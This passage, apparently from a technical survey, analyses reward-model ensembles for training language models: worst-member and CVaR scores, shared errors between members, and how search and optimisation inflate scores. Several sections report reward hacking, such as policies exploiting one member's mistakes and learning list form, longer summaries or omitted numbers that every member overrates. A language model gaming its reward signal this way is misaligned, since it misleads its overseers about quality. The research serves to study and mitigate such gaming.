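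In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the next best method scored 1.7. In a reaching task, PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps in a region of unknown value, while the mean-reward method spent 13.5. Both spent a similar time at the target. The paper reports the trash and Boxing results at the best value of w, which favours PG-BROIL, and Boxing and reaching had only three training runs per method. In the trash task, the 5% tail of 20 draws is the single worst draw, so the result is about mixing the mean with that draw.

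Training became unstable when w was close to 0. In the navigation task, the policy trained only on CVaR ended with a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with w = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspected that the instability arose because reward functions enter and leave the tail abruptly. They tried entropic risk, whose weights change smoothly, but the results were similar.

The same update could train a language model. With five reward models and α at or below 0.2, the tail term would train the policy on each batch using only the reward model with the lowest average. The policy could then exploit that model's mistakes on individual responses in the batch without any penalty from the other four. Response-level scoring avoids this weakness.

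### Offsets between members

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant, which can be any function of the prompt. Tail scores are damaged when this constant differs between ensemble members. Shifting every member's scores by the same amount shifts all tail scores equally and leaves rankings unchanged, but shifting them by different amounts can change which member gives the lowest score.

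| | Raw scores | Lowest | Minus reference scores (4, 0) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Policy B | 4, 2 | 2 | 0, 2 | 0 |

Under the worst-member rule, B wins on raw scores. But A wins after the reference policy's scores are subtracted, because member 1 scores the reference four points higher than member 2 does. The raw and subtracted scores fit the preference data equally well. The subtraction doesn't affect the comparison by mean score, since the two policies tie at 3 before it and at 1 after it.

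Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and median of such scores meaningless unless training removes each member's freedom to add a constant to all its scores for a prompt. They add a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. For every member, a score of zero then corresponds to a response about as good as the average one in the data.

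Subtracting a reference policy's scores achieves something similar after training. At the policy level, each member's offsets average to a single number, so the developer needs only one reference value per member, provided that both policies answer the same prompts. Response-level scoring needs a reference value for every member on every prompt. Estimating each value from k sampled responses adds noise with 1/k the variance of a single response's score, and taking the minimum over members turns this noise into extra pessimism.

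The reference cancels an arbitrary constant, but it can also change which policy wins. If policy B is the reference, B scores 0 under both members and A scores (1, −1), so B wins. If A is the reference, A wins by the same margin. A policy always has no risk relative to itself, so the choice of reference decides which behaviour counts as riskless. The tail then measures how confident the developer can be of improving on that behaviour. If the reference would be terrible under some reward function, a policy that is slightly better will still have a positive score.

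In BROIL this effect is deliberate. When reward is a weighted sum of features, the gain over the demonstrator is the weight vector times the difference in how often the two policies encounter each feature, so uncertainty about a feature cancels if both encounter it equally often. This favors imitating the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and allows departures where the posterior leaves little uncertainty. It explains the grid result. The cautious policy scored in absolute terms crossed one red cell to finish sooner, because white cells might also carry a penalty. When policies were scored relative to a demonstrator who used only white cells, the risk came from entering red cells.

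*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* subtracts the baseline from each member's score before taking the minimum for each response. It trains each member on a separate part of the data, and the member's baseline for a prompt is its average implicit reward on responses from the other parts. With high probability, the resulting score does not overstate a response's advantage over the average response in the data. The proof needs at least 3.5 · ln(XA²/δ) members for X prompts, A possible responses and a failure probability of δ. That is 43 members for 100 prompts with ten possible responses each and δ = 0.05, so the guarantee does not explain why two or three members were enough to stabilise training in the paper's experiments.

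### Noise from a finite set of prompts

A developer estimates each J_i from a finite number of prompts, so the m values contain sampling noise as well as disagreement between the members. This noise lowers the expected tail score, because the plug-in CVaR is the minimum of several weighted averages of the members' values, and mean-zero errors can only reduce the expected value of a minimum. This downward bias opposes the optimism that comes from having few members.

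The size depends on whether the members score the same prompts. Consider a policy whose value has a standard deviation of 0.2 across reward functions. On individual prompts, scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 that all members share, because some prompts are harder than others, and with a further standard deviation of 1 that is specific to each member. If every member scores its own sample of n prompts, the variance between their averages is

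0.2² + (2² + 1²)/n.

If all members score the same responses to the same prompts, the shared variation shifts every member's average equally, so the variance between members is only 0.2² + 1²/n. The table gives the expected lowest value of five members relative to the policy's mean, assuming normal distributions. The true 10% CVaR is −0.35.

| Prompts | Separate prompts for each member | Same prompts for all members |
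|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| 100 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Unlimited | −0.23 | −0.23 |

With 25 separate prompts the estimate is much too low, with 100 the two biases happen to cancel almost exactly, and with 1,000 the estimate is too high. Enlarging the test set can therefore raise the tail score from −0.57 to −0.25 even though the policy and the reward models are unchanged. Noise can also distort a ranking, because a policy whose scores vary more between prompts looks riskier even when the reward models agree about its average.

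Response-level scoring corresponds to the second column with a single prompt, where the expected lowest value is −1.19. Averaging over more prompts does not reduce this pessimism, because the developer takes the minimum before averaging.

Using the same prompts for all members is usually better, and PG-BROIL does so by scoring each trajectory under every reward function. This needs more computation but no new trajectories. However, with 100 shared prompts, an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all five averages together, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This error is as large as the genuine spread between reward functions, but it doesn't show up in the members' disagreement. Testing the reference policy on the same prompts removes the part of this error that comes from prompt difficulty, because difficulty affects both policies' scores.

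## Errors that every member shares

Using more prompts or comparing with a reference policy reduces the error that all the reward models share when the sampled prompts happen to be hard. Neither helps if every reward model overrates the same kind of response, such as lists, and training makes the policy produce more of it than the reference policy does.

### The shared-error model

Afrin and Shihab describe the scores of such an ensemble with a model that, leaving out each member's arbitrary constant for the prompt, comes to

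r_i = q + c + u_i.

Suppose member i scores a response as q + c + u_i, where q is the response's true quality, c is the error common to all members, and u_i is member i's individual error. Suppose also that c and the u_i are independent with mean zero, and that every u_i has the same variance, Var(u). Each member's total error then has variance σ² = Var(c) + Var(u), and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ = Var(c)/σ², because they share only c.

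Averaging m members divides the variance of the individual part by m and leaves c as it was. The error of the ensemble mean therefore has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/m = σ² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m.

For m independent members it would be σ²/m. The ensemble mean is thus as accurate as the mean of

m_eff = m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent members, and this number is the effective size of the ensemble. For m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 it is 5/3, or 1.67. Ten members give 1.82, and no number of members gives more than 1/ρ = 2. Leslie Kish used the same formula in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another.

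### What the spread between members measures

Subtracting the ensemble mean from a member's score removes both q and c:

r_i − r̄ = u_i − ū.

The sample variance of the scores therefore estimates only the variance of the members' individual errors, Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ², whatever the size of the shared error. Adding members makes this estimate more precise, but the estimate still excludes the shared error.

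Suppose that a policy with the five values 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 switches to list form, that its true quality stays the same, and that every member gives lists one extra point. The values become 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The cautious scores (VaR, CVaR, the worst-member score, mean minus variance and entropic risk) all rise by exactly one point, as the plain mean does, so none of them protects against this error.

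How misleading the tail becomes depends on ρ. The table assumes normal errors and treats the true value as fixed. The true value lies below all five members' estimates when all five errors are positive. The last column assumes an ensemble so large that its 10% quantile has no sampling error.

| ρ | Effective size of 5 members | Largest possible effective size | Chance that the truth is below all 5 members | Chance that the truth is below a very large ensemble's 10% quantile |
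|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no limit | 3% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 27% | 23% |

At ρ = 0.5 the chances are 1 in 6 and 10%, the same as for posterior draws. If the true reward function is one more draw from the posterior, each member's error is its own deviation from the posterior mean minus the truth's deviation. All members share the truth's deviation, which has the same variance as each member's own, so ρ is 1/2. Correct posterior draws therefore share an error of this size, and their spread allows for it.

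Any further common error, from a wrong prior or a habit of the annotators, raises ρ above 1/2. The sample tail is then not cautious enough, and adding members does not correct it. As m grows, the plug-in 10% CVaR converges to 1.75 standard deviations of u below the mean, but a developer with no other information about the policy's value would need a margin of 1.75 standard deviations of c. At ρ = 0.75, the plug-in margin is 0.88σ and the required margin is 1.52σ. Below ρ = 1/2, the tail of a large ensemble is more cautious than necessary, as it was for independent measurements.

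ρ can also be higher for a whole policy than for single responses. Members' individual errors average out over many prompts if they vary at random between responses, but a preference for lists that all members share does not. If the members' values for a policy agree closely, those values may therefore contain little except quality and shared error.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

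A cleverer statistic than the variance would not help. Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines. Take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the candidate responses. Replace the true quality q by q + h, and the shared error c by c − h. Each score is now

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_i = q + c + u_i,

which is the score it was before. Every mean, variance, quantile or correlation that a developer can compute from the scores also stays the same. The scores therefore fit any division of q + c into quality and shared error, including one in which the shared error is zero. The requirement that h average zero is only a convention, since a constant would belong to the prompt's offset.

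Three members and two responses make the point concrete. The individual errors are −1, 0 and 1 throughout.

| Response | Scores | If lists are better | If both are equally good | If prose is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 3, 4, 5 | quality 4, shared error 0 | quality 3, shared error 1 | quality 2, shared error 2 |
| Prose | 1, 2, 3 | quality 2, shared error 0 | quality 3, shared error −1 | quality 4, shared error −2 |

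All three members prefer the list by two points in every case. A fourth member, or a thousandth, would only add another individual error.

The proof assumes nothing about the form of the shared error, so a developer can avoid its conclusion by making assumptions about that form. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, treats quality and shared biases as separate hidden factors and recovers them without correct labels if its structural assumptions hold. A developer who uses CARE therefore relies on those assumptions instead of outside evidence.

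The limit also explains why disagreement can be a poor filter. Discarding responses that the members disagree about removes hard cases but keeps those where all members share an error. Afrin and Shihab recount that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that a language-model ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that choosing new training examples by that uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because all started from one pretrained model.

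### Two outside anchors

Measuring the shared error requires an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an answer checker, a human rating or a held-out reward model. Let the anchor's score be q + η, where η is its error, and let e = c + ū be the error of the ensemble mean. Subtracting the anchor's score from the ensemble mean gives e − η, which has variance Var(e) + Var(η) if η is independent of e. The anchor's noise looks exactly like a shared error because the developer subtracts the same noisy number from every member's score. This leaves the disagreement between members unchanged, so that disagreement can't reveal the noise.

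With a second anchor, the developer can multiply the two measured errors instead of squaring one of them. For errors with mean zero, the average product is

E[(e − η₁)(e − η₂)] = Var(e) − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with the ensemble's error and with each other, the last three terms vanish, leaving only the quantity wanted. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with four members and ρ = 0.5, the true variance was 0.625. A single anchor with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

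The conditions matter more than the algebra. Suppose both anchors are reward models that have the ensemble's shared error c, plus independent noise of their own. Each of the three covariances then equals Var(c), and the formula returns

Var(c) + Var(u)/m − 2Var(c) + Var(c) = Var(u)/m.

The estimate no longer includes the shared error, so the ensemble's members appear independent. If instead the two anchors share an error that the ensemble lacks, the estimate is too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge.

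Such pairs are hard to find. The two researchers compared reward models from the Llama and Mistral families as anchors. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so at least one of them was a bad measure of quality there. The researchers had unit tests for programming problems, but the small model that wrote the answers passed none, so there was no variation in quality to measure.

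They also turned the correction into a certificate, an upper limit on the ensemble's error that holds with a stated probability. For each problem, the procedure takes two responses and computes the difference between their measured errors, once with each anchor. Taking the difference removes the prompt's offset. Half the product of the two differences, averaged over problems, estimates the variance of the error. Adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper limit on the variance, which in turn limits how far a search over candidates can overstate quality.

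On GSM8K the certificate was valid but uninformative. With scores and anchors between 0 and 1, each difference can be as large as 2. For 80 problems and a failure probability of 2.5%, the margin is

2 · 2 · √(ln(1/0.025)/(2 · 80)) = 0.61,

while the median variance estimate was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, aggregation rule and number of candidates, the resulting limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. The guarantee never failed because no outcome could have violated it. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

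The task was also a weak test of the two-anchor idea. Exact match with the correct answer defined quality and was also the first anchor, so that anchor had no error. Squaring its differences would have given the variance without a second anchor. Adding a learned reward model as the second anchor can only introduce bias. In particular, the estimate will be too low if this model and the ensemble make the same mistakes. Open-ended tasks, where developers most need reward models, have no exact checker.

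### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the first experiment that clearly showed shared errors in language-model ensembles. For each task, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. They used T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. From the 25 models they built two kinds of five-model ensemble. A fine-tuning ensemble starts from one pretrained model and varies only the fine-tuning seed, while a pretraining ensemble uses five separately pretrained models.

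When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the model making the picks scored them 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored these picks 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. A fine-tuning ensemble would therefore have detected an overstatement of 0.25, less than half of the 0.53 measured with separately pretrained models. The true overstatement was probably larger still, because all 25 models had the same architecture and were trained on the same preference data.

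Greater diversity among ensemble members led to better choices. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the starting policy. Both ensembles use the plain mean of the scores from their 3-billion-parameter members.

| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
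| Helpful assistant, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Cautious aggregation added little. For the pretraining ensemble on summaries, the mean won 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. The two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, came out slightly ahead of the mean only with smaller reward models. Penalizing disagreement helps when individual errors dominate, so these results suggest that such errors mattered less in the larger models.

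Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point and produced larger failures. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the reward assigned by the larger model from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model. With a fine-tuning ensemble, the reward fell from 1.50 to 0.04. Diversity in pretraining prevented most of the collapse, but the reward still fell from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble.

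The larger T5 model was a flawed reference because it had learned from the same preference data, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those data. The new evaluation confirmed the advantage of ensembles, although on the assistant task the two kinds did not differ significantly in best-of-32 selection. It also showed more reward hacking, as policies won less often the further they moved from their starting point.

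Five failures survived even in the pretraining ensembles:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, against about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied much more from the original post, and the longest sequence in common with it doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
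- They also left out numbers, which makes a factual error less likely and the summary less useful.

Policies trained on single members mostly developed the same habits. On the news task, where brevity is an easy way to avoid errors, ensembles of either kind brought only small gains. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the data. Optimisation moves the policy into those distant regions, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

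These reward models are old and small by current standards, and language models did all the judging, so the numbers may not carry over to newer systems. The shared habits are harder to dismiss, because length and use of lists can be measured without a judge. The gap between models with the same pretraining and models with different pretraining also did not close as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

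### Measured effective sizes

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective size of a panel of four public reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The effective size was 1.56 for responses from one small language model and 1.49 for those from another. Pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective size of only 1.09 to 1.16. These measurements include no pairs from different families, so they do not show how much mixing families helps.

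A held-out Llama reward model stood in for true quality, and its noise adds to the apparent shared error. For the panel with an effective size of 1.56, the error variance on standardised scores was 1.09 for the mean and about 1.70 for an average member. If noise in the Llama model made up 0.5 of each figure, the effective size would be (1.70 − 0.5)/(1.09 − 0.5), or 2.0. If the noise were 0.89, the four members would be fully independent. Noise of 0.5 is plausible, given that the two learned anchors had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on mathematics. But the Llama model may also share some of the panel's errors, which would make the shared error look smaller. The figure of 1.5 is therefore a rough indication.

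*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges and used a better anchor, counting the majority label from 100 people as correct for each item. The judges had to decide, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective size of 2.18 out of nine and a ceiling of 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The first five judges alone gave 1.96. Two other datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a test of pairwise preferences, the task closest to reward modelling, gave 2.0.

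The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the two votes in the main analysis. Grouping items more finely by difficulty explained somewhat more, but most of the gap remained on every dataset.

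The judges in Kohli's study were general-purpose models that choose labels, not reward models that give scores, so the effective size does not transfer directly. The pattern of errors is still relevant to tail scores. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. A penalty for disagreement would be zero on all of these items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

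Effective size is based on variance, so it can be high even when all members share a rare failure. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, and all members overrate 1% of responses by five points. The shared error then has a variance of about 0.25, ρ is 0.2, and five members have an effective size of 2.8, which is higher than for any panel above. Yet a policy that learns to produce those responses gains five points from every member.

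### Initialisation, model size and ensemble type

Developers influence how similar ensemble members are by choosing their starting points and which parts to vary. *RewardUQ* compares such choices on RewardBench, using Qwen 3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and versions of up to 8 billion that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It covers 20 small heads on frozen features, eight low-rank adapters, 20 dropout masks and one Bayesian linear head. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals for the two responses do not overlap.

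The starting model and its size had the most effect. The frozen-feature methods depended most on starting from a preference-tuned model. The adapters and the dropout model also update the language model itself, so they depended less on this and did better than the frozen-feature methods when starting from generic models.

Larger models were usually more accurate, but their uncertainty estimates improved less. Confident correct predictions increased faster than confident wrong ones declined, and *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns to greater overconfidence. At 32 billion parameters, the bounds from the ensemble of heads on a generic model became much less reliable. For small models, most predicted preference probabilities were near 50%, and the few confident ones were slightly too confident.

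The calibration test uses recorded preferences, so it can detect an error that all members share, which the spread among members cannot reveal. It can detect such errors only for the kinds of response in the test set, and only relative to the preferences of the people or models that supplied the labels. If annotators favour long answers, a reward model with the same bias will look well calibrated.

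All members of each ensemble in the comparison start from the same pretrained model, as in the fine-tuning ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, which detected less than half of the visible overstatement. Starting every member from the same preference-tuned model probably makes them more accurate but also more alike, since they inherit any errors that model learned from its 26 million pairs. Members that start from different tuned models might be as accurate and share fewer errors, but *RewardUQ* does not test this.

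## How selection inflates the estimated tail

Reward models can mislead a developer even when they share no error, because developers usually score many policies and keep the one with the highest score, or train a policy towards a high score. Either way, part of the resulting policy's score is due to luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that if people take value estimates at face value and pick the highest, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

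### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has an independent standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

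The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then often the one selected. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figures for this case, which a simulation error had made too low. If neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, although the best option is selected 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

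The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that picking the option with the highest estimate may well be the right choice, even though the estimate overstates what that choice will bring. The post considers someone who picks the better option in each of many situations and then averages the winning estimates. Best-of-n sampling does the same across prompts, and averaging over more prompts does not remove the bias. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of three equally good responses to each of 10,000 prompts overstates their average quality by 0.85, the same as with one prompt, but with a much smaller margin of error.

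Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior distribution over the true values before comparing options. If the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance V, and the errors are normally distributed with variance s², the corrected estimate is V/(V + s²) times the original. When s² is the same for all options, this lowers the winner's estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged. When s² differs between options, the winner can change. With V = 1, an estimate of 2 with s² = 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with s² = 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8. To apply this to an ensemble, a developer has to know s², which cannot be calculated from the members' disagreement because it includes any error they share.

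The remedy also explains why the curse still applies to estimates from posterior draws. If a developer could compute the exact posterior CVaR of every policy, picking the highest would not inflate it, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. But a developer with five draws has only an estimate for each policy, and the highest estimate tends to be too high because it is partly due to which five were drawn.

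### A search among equally good policies

Suppose N candidate policies are equally good, and each of five ensemble members gives each policy an independent standard normal value. Every policy has an expected value of 0 and a true 10% CVaR of −1.75. The developer keeps the policy whose lowest score across the five members is highest.

A policy's worst-member score exceeds w only if all five of its values do, which has probability (1 − Φ(w))^5. The winning score is at most w if no policy exceeds w, so

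P(winning score ≤ w) = (1 − (1 − Φ(w))^5)^N.

Setting this to 1/2 gives the median winning score:

1 − Φ(w) = (1 − 2^(−1/N))^(1/5).

For N = 100, the right-hand side is 0.370, so w is 0.33. The fourth column of the table assumes, as the posterior reading does, that the true reward function is one more independent draw.

| Candidates | Winner's worst-member score (median) | Excess over the true 10% CVaR | Chance that the winner's true value is below all five members | Winner's mean score if the mean decides (median) |
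|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.13 | 0.63 | 17% | 0 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 1.55 | 43% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 2.48 | 77% | 1.43 |

The 0.63 in the first row comes from having only five members, and searching over 1,000 candidates adds another 1.86. The true value falls below the worst-member score one time in six for an unselected policy, but three times in four for the winner of this search. The ensemble would need about 180 members for the winner's median score to come down to the true CVaR, compared with 17 if there were only one candidate.

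As the number of candidates grows, the winning worst-member score overstates the tail long before it overstates the expected value. With ten candidates, its median is −0.21, still below the true expected value of 0. All five members rate a given policy above 0 with probability 1/32, so with 22 or more candidates it is more likely than not that at least one policy has five positive values and the winning score overstates the expected value too.

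With 1,000 candidates, selecting by the mean overstates the expected value by 1.43, while selecting by the worst member overstates it by 0.73. The worst-member rule overstates it less because its score starts lower. The search still raises the worst-member score more than the mean, by 1.86 compared with 1.43, because the lowest of five values is noisier than their average.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining reward-model scores on 120 GSM8K problems, with five reward models choosing among 32 answers from a small language model. The minimum picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the plain mean 10.0%, a difference well within sampling error. On centred scores, which leave out a constant discount, the minimum showed more overstatement than the mean. The language model solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could not distinguish well between the rules on answer quality.

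A large search can make the worst-member rule pick riskier policies over safer ones. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates have values with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half a standard deviation of 2, all with mean 0. Given one policy of each kind, the rule usually picks the safer one. Among all 1,000, however, the winning score is almost always positive, and a policy with more widely spread values is more likely to have five high ones. The winner comes from the riskier half about 94% of the time, and policies in that half have a true 10% CVaR of −3.51.

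The assumption that a member's values are independent across candidates is extreme. If the candidates are variants of one policy, a member that overrates one of them probably overrates the others by a similar amount, and this shared error gives no candidate an advantage. When a member's values for any two candidates have correlation c, the search raises the winning mean by √(1 − c) times as much as it would with independent values, which is half as much at c = 0.75.

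### A bound on what a search can gain

Afrin and Shihab bound the overstatement without assuming that candidates are independent. Let z_k be the error of the ensemble mean for candidate k. They assume that this error is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v, meaning that E[exp(λz_k)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ, so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. Since the exponential is convex, and the largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum,

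exp(λ · E[max z_k]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max z_k)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λz_k)] ≤ N · exp(λ²v/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max z_k] ≤ (log N)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log N/v), where

E[max z_k] ≤ √(2v log N).

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so a bound on the largest error also limits how much the ensemble mean overstates the winner's quality, apart from a constant offset for the prompt.

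In the worked case v is 1/5, and the bound is 0.96, 1.36 and 1.66 for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. The winner's mean score averages 0.69, 1.12 and 1.45. If the members' errors had a correlation of 0.5, v would be 0.6 and the bounds would be 73% higher. At that correlation, adding more members could never bring the bound below √(log N), which is 2.63 for 1,000 candidates.

The winner's quality can also fall short of the best candidate's, by at most 2√(2v log N) on average. The factor of two arises because the ensemble members may score the winner too high and the best candidate too low. In 120 simulated settings, the shortfall never exceeded 12% of its bound, and the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its own bound.

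The proof covers any weighted average of the members, with v adjusted, as long as the developer fixes the weights in advance. It doesn't cover the minimum, which gives all the weight to the lowest-scoring member, because that member can change from one response to the next. But the lowest score never exceeds the mean, so with the offsets removed, the minimum overstates the winner's quality by no more than the ensemble mean does for the same response, and √(2v log N) limits both. The bound on the shortfall doesn't carry over, since a single member with a large negative error can make the minimum reject the best candidate. Neither bound limits the overstatement of CVaR, which in the worked case is always 1.75 larger than the overstatement of expected value.

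Best-of-N sampling links N to KL divergence. Let u be a response's rank in the starting policy's score distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Under the starting policy u is uniform, and under best-of-N it has density N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore

log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of log u under best-of-N is −1/N. This assumes that no two responses tie. For N = 10, 100 and 1,000 the divergence is 1.40, 3.62 and 5.91. For large N it is nearly log N − 1, so the bound on overstatement grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, the distance measure that Gao and colleagues used for their curves.

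### What a guarantee requires after a search

The concentration bounds for a single policy assumed that the developer fixed the policy before looking at its scores. A union bound extends them to a search over N candidates, provided the developer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any scores. If the bound fails for each candidate with probability at most δ/N, it fails for at least one of them with probability at most δ. It therefore holds for the selected policy with probability at least 1 − δ, however the developer chose it from the list.

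For Pariente and Indelman's CVaR bound, this means replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ), so the bound exceeds the lowest possible reward only if m is greater than ln(N/δ)/(2α²). The simpler VaR bound uses the lowest member's value, which is above the VaR with probability (1 − α)^m, so the developer needs N(1 − α)^m ≤ δ. The table uses 95% confidence.

| Candidates | Members for the CVaR bound, α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | Members for the VaR bound, α = 0.1 |
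|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 150 | 600 | 29 |
| 10 | 67 | 265 | 1,060 | 51 |
| 100 | 96 | 381 | 1,521 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 124 | 496 | 1,981 | 94 |

The number of members required rises only with the logarithm of N, so a search over 1,000 candidates needs a little more than three times as many as a single policy. A developer with hundreds of posterior draws could meet that requirement, but one with five reward models could not. After a search over 1,000 policies, five members support only the conclusion that the winner's lowest value lies below the 86% quantile of its own distribution, compared with the 45% quantile for a policy fixed in advance.

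Mhammedi and colleagues prove a bound that does not require a finite list of policies. The developer fixes a prior distribution over policies and chooses another distribution after seeing the scores. The bound on the error then depends on the KL divergence of the second distribution from the first, divided by αm. Unlike the divergence used for best-of-N, which is between distributions over responses, this one is between distributions over policies. If the prior is uniform over N policies and the developer chooses one of them, the divergence is log N, so selection has the same effect as in the union bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, one term of the bound falls below 0.1 with about 3,500 ensemble members for a single policy, and about 7,250 after a search over 1,000 policies.

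### Directions that raise every member's score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps that each depend on earlier scores, rather than picking a policy from a list. Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to candidates that depend on earlier scores, provided that each new candidate's error is still sub-Gaussian given everything that came before. They do not claim that the extension covers policy training, where this condition can fail.

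Suppose a policy's value depends linearly on d features of its behaviour, such as answer length or how often it uses lists, and member i weights these features by a vector w_i. Changing the features by θ then changes member i's value by w_i · θ. Suppose also that the weights are pure noise, so no change has any true effect. The question is how often some θ still raises the value under all m members.

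This always happens when m is at most d. The m equations w_i · θ = 1 have a solution as long as no member's weights are a linear combination of the others', and with continuous noise this holds with probability one. With five or more features, five members therefore always agree on some worthless change.

For larger ensembles, the answer comes from J. G. Wendel's 1962 theorem. *From bocce to positivity* (Morrison, 2013) gives a proof. Because the noise is symmetric, w_i and −w_i are equally likely, so all 2^m ways of flipping the members' signs are equally likely. The changes that leave a given member's score the same form a plane (or hyperplane) through the origin. These planes divide the space of changes into regions, each with its own pattern of signs across the members. The chance that the all-positive pattern occurs is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^m.

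To count the regions, add the planes one at a time. The m-th plane splits every region it passes through. The number of regions it splits equals the number of pieces into which the earlier planes cut the new plane itself, which has one dimension fewer. If R(m, d) is the number of regions, then R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1), and this leads to

P(some change raises all m values) = 2^(−(m−1)) · Σ C(m − 1, j), summed over j from 0 to d − 1.

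This is also the chance of getting fewer than d heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When m = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times. Each is equally likely to be that one, so the probability is exactly 1/2.

| Features d | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 75% | 31% | 2% |
| 3 | 100% | 69% | 9% |
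| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With many features, the switch is abrupt. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) places it around m/d = 2, over a range of ratios whose width shrinks like 1/√d. With 1,000 features, the probability that all members agree on some change falls from about 99% with 1,900 members to about 1% with 2,100.

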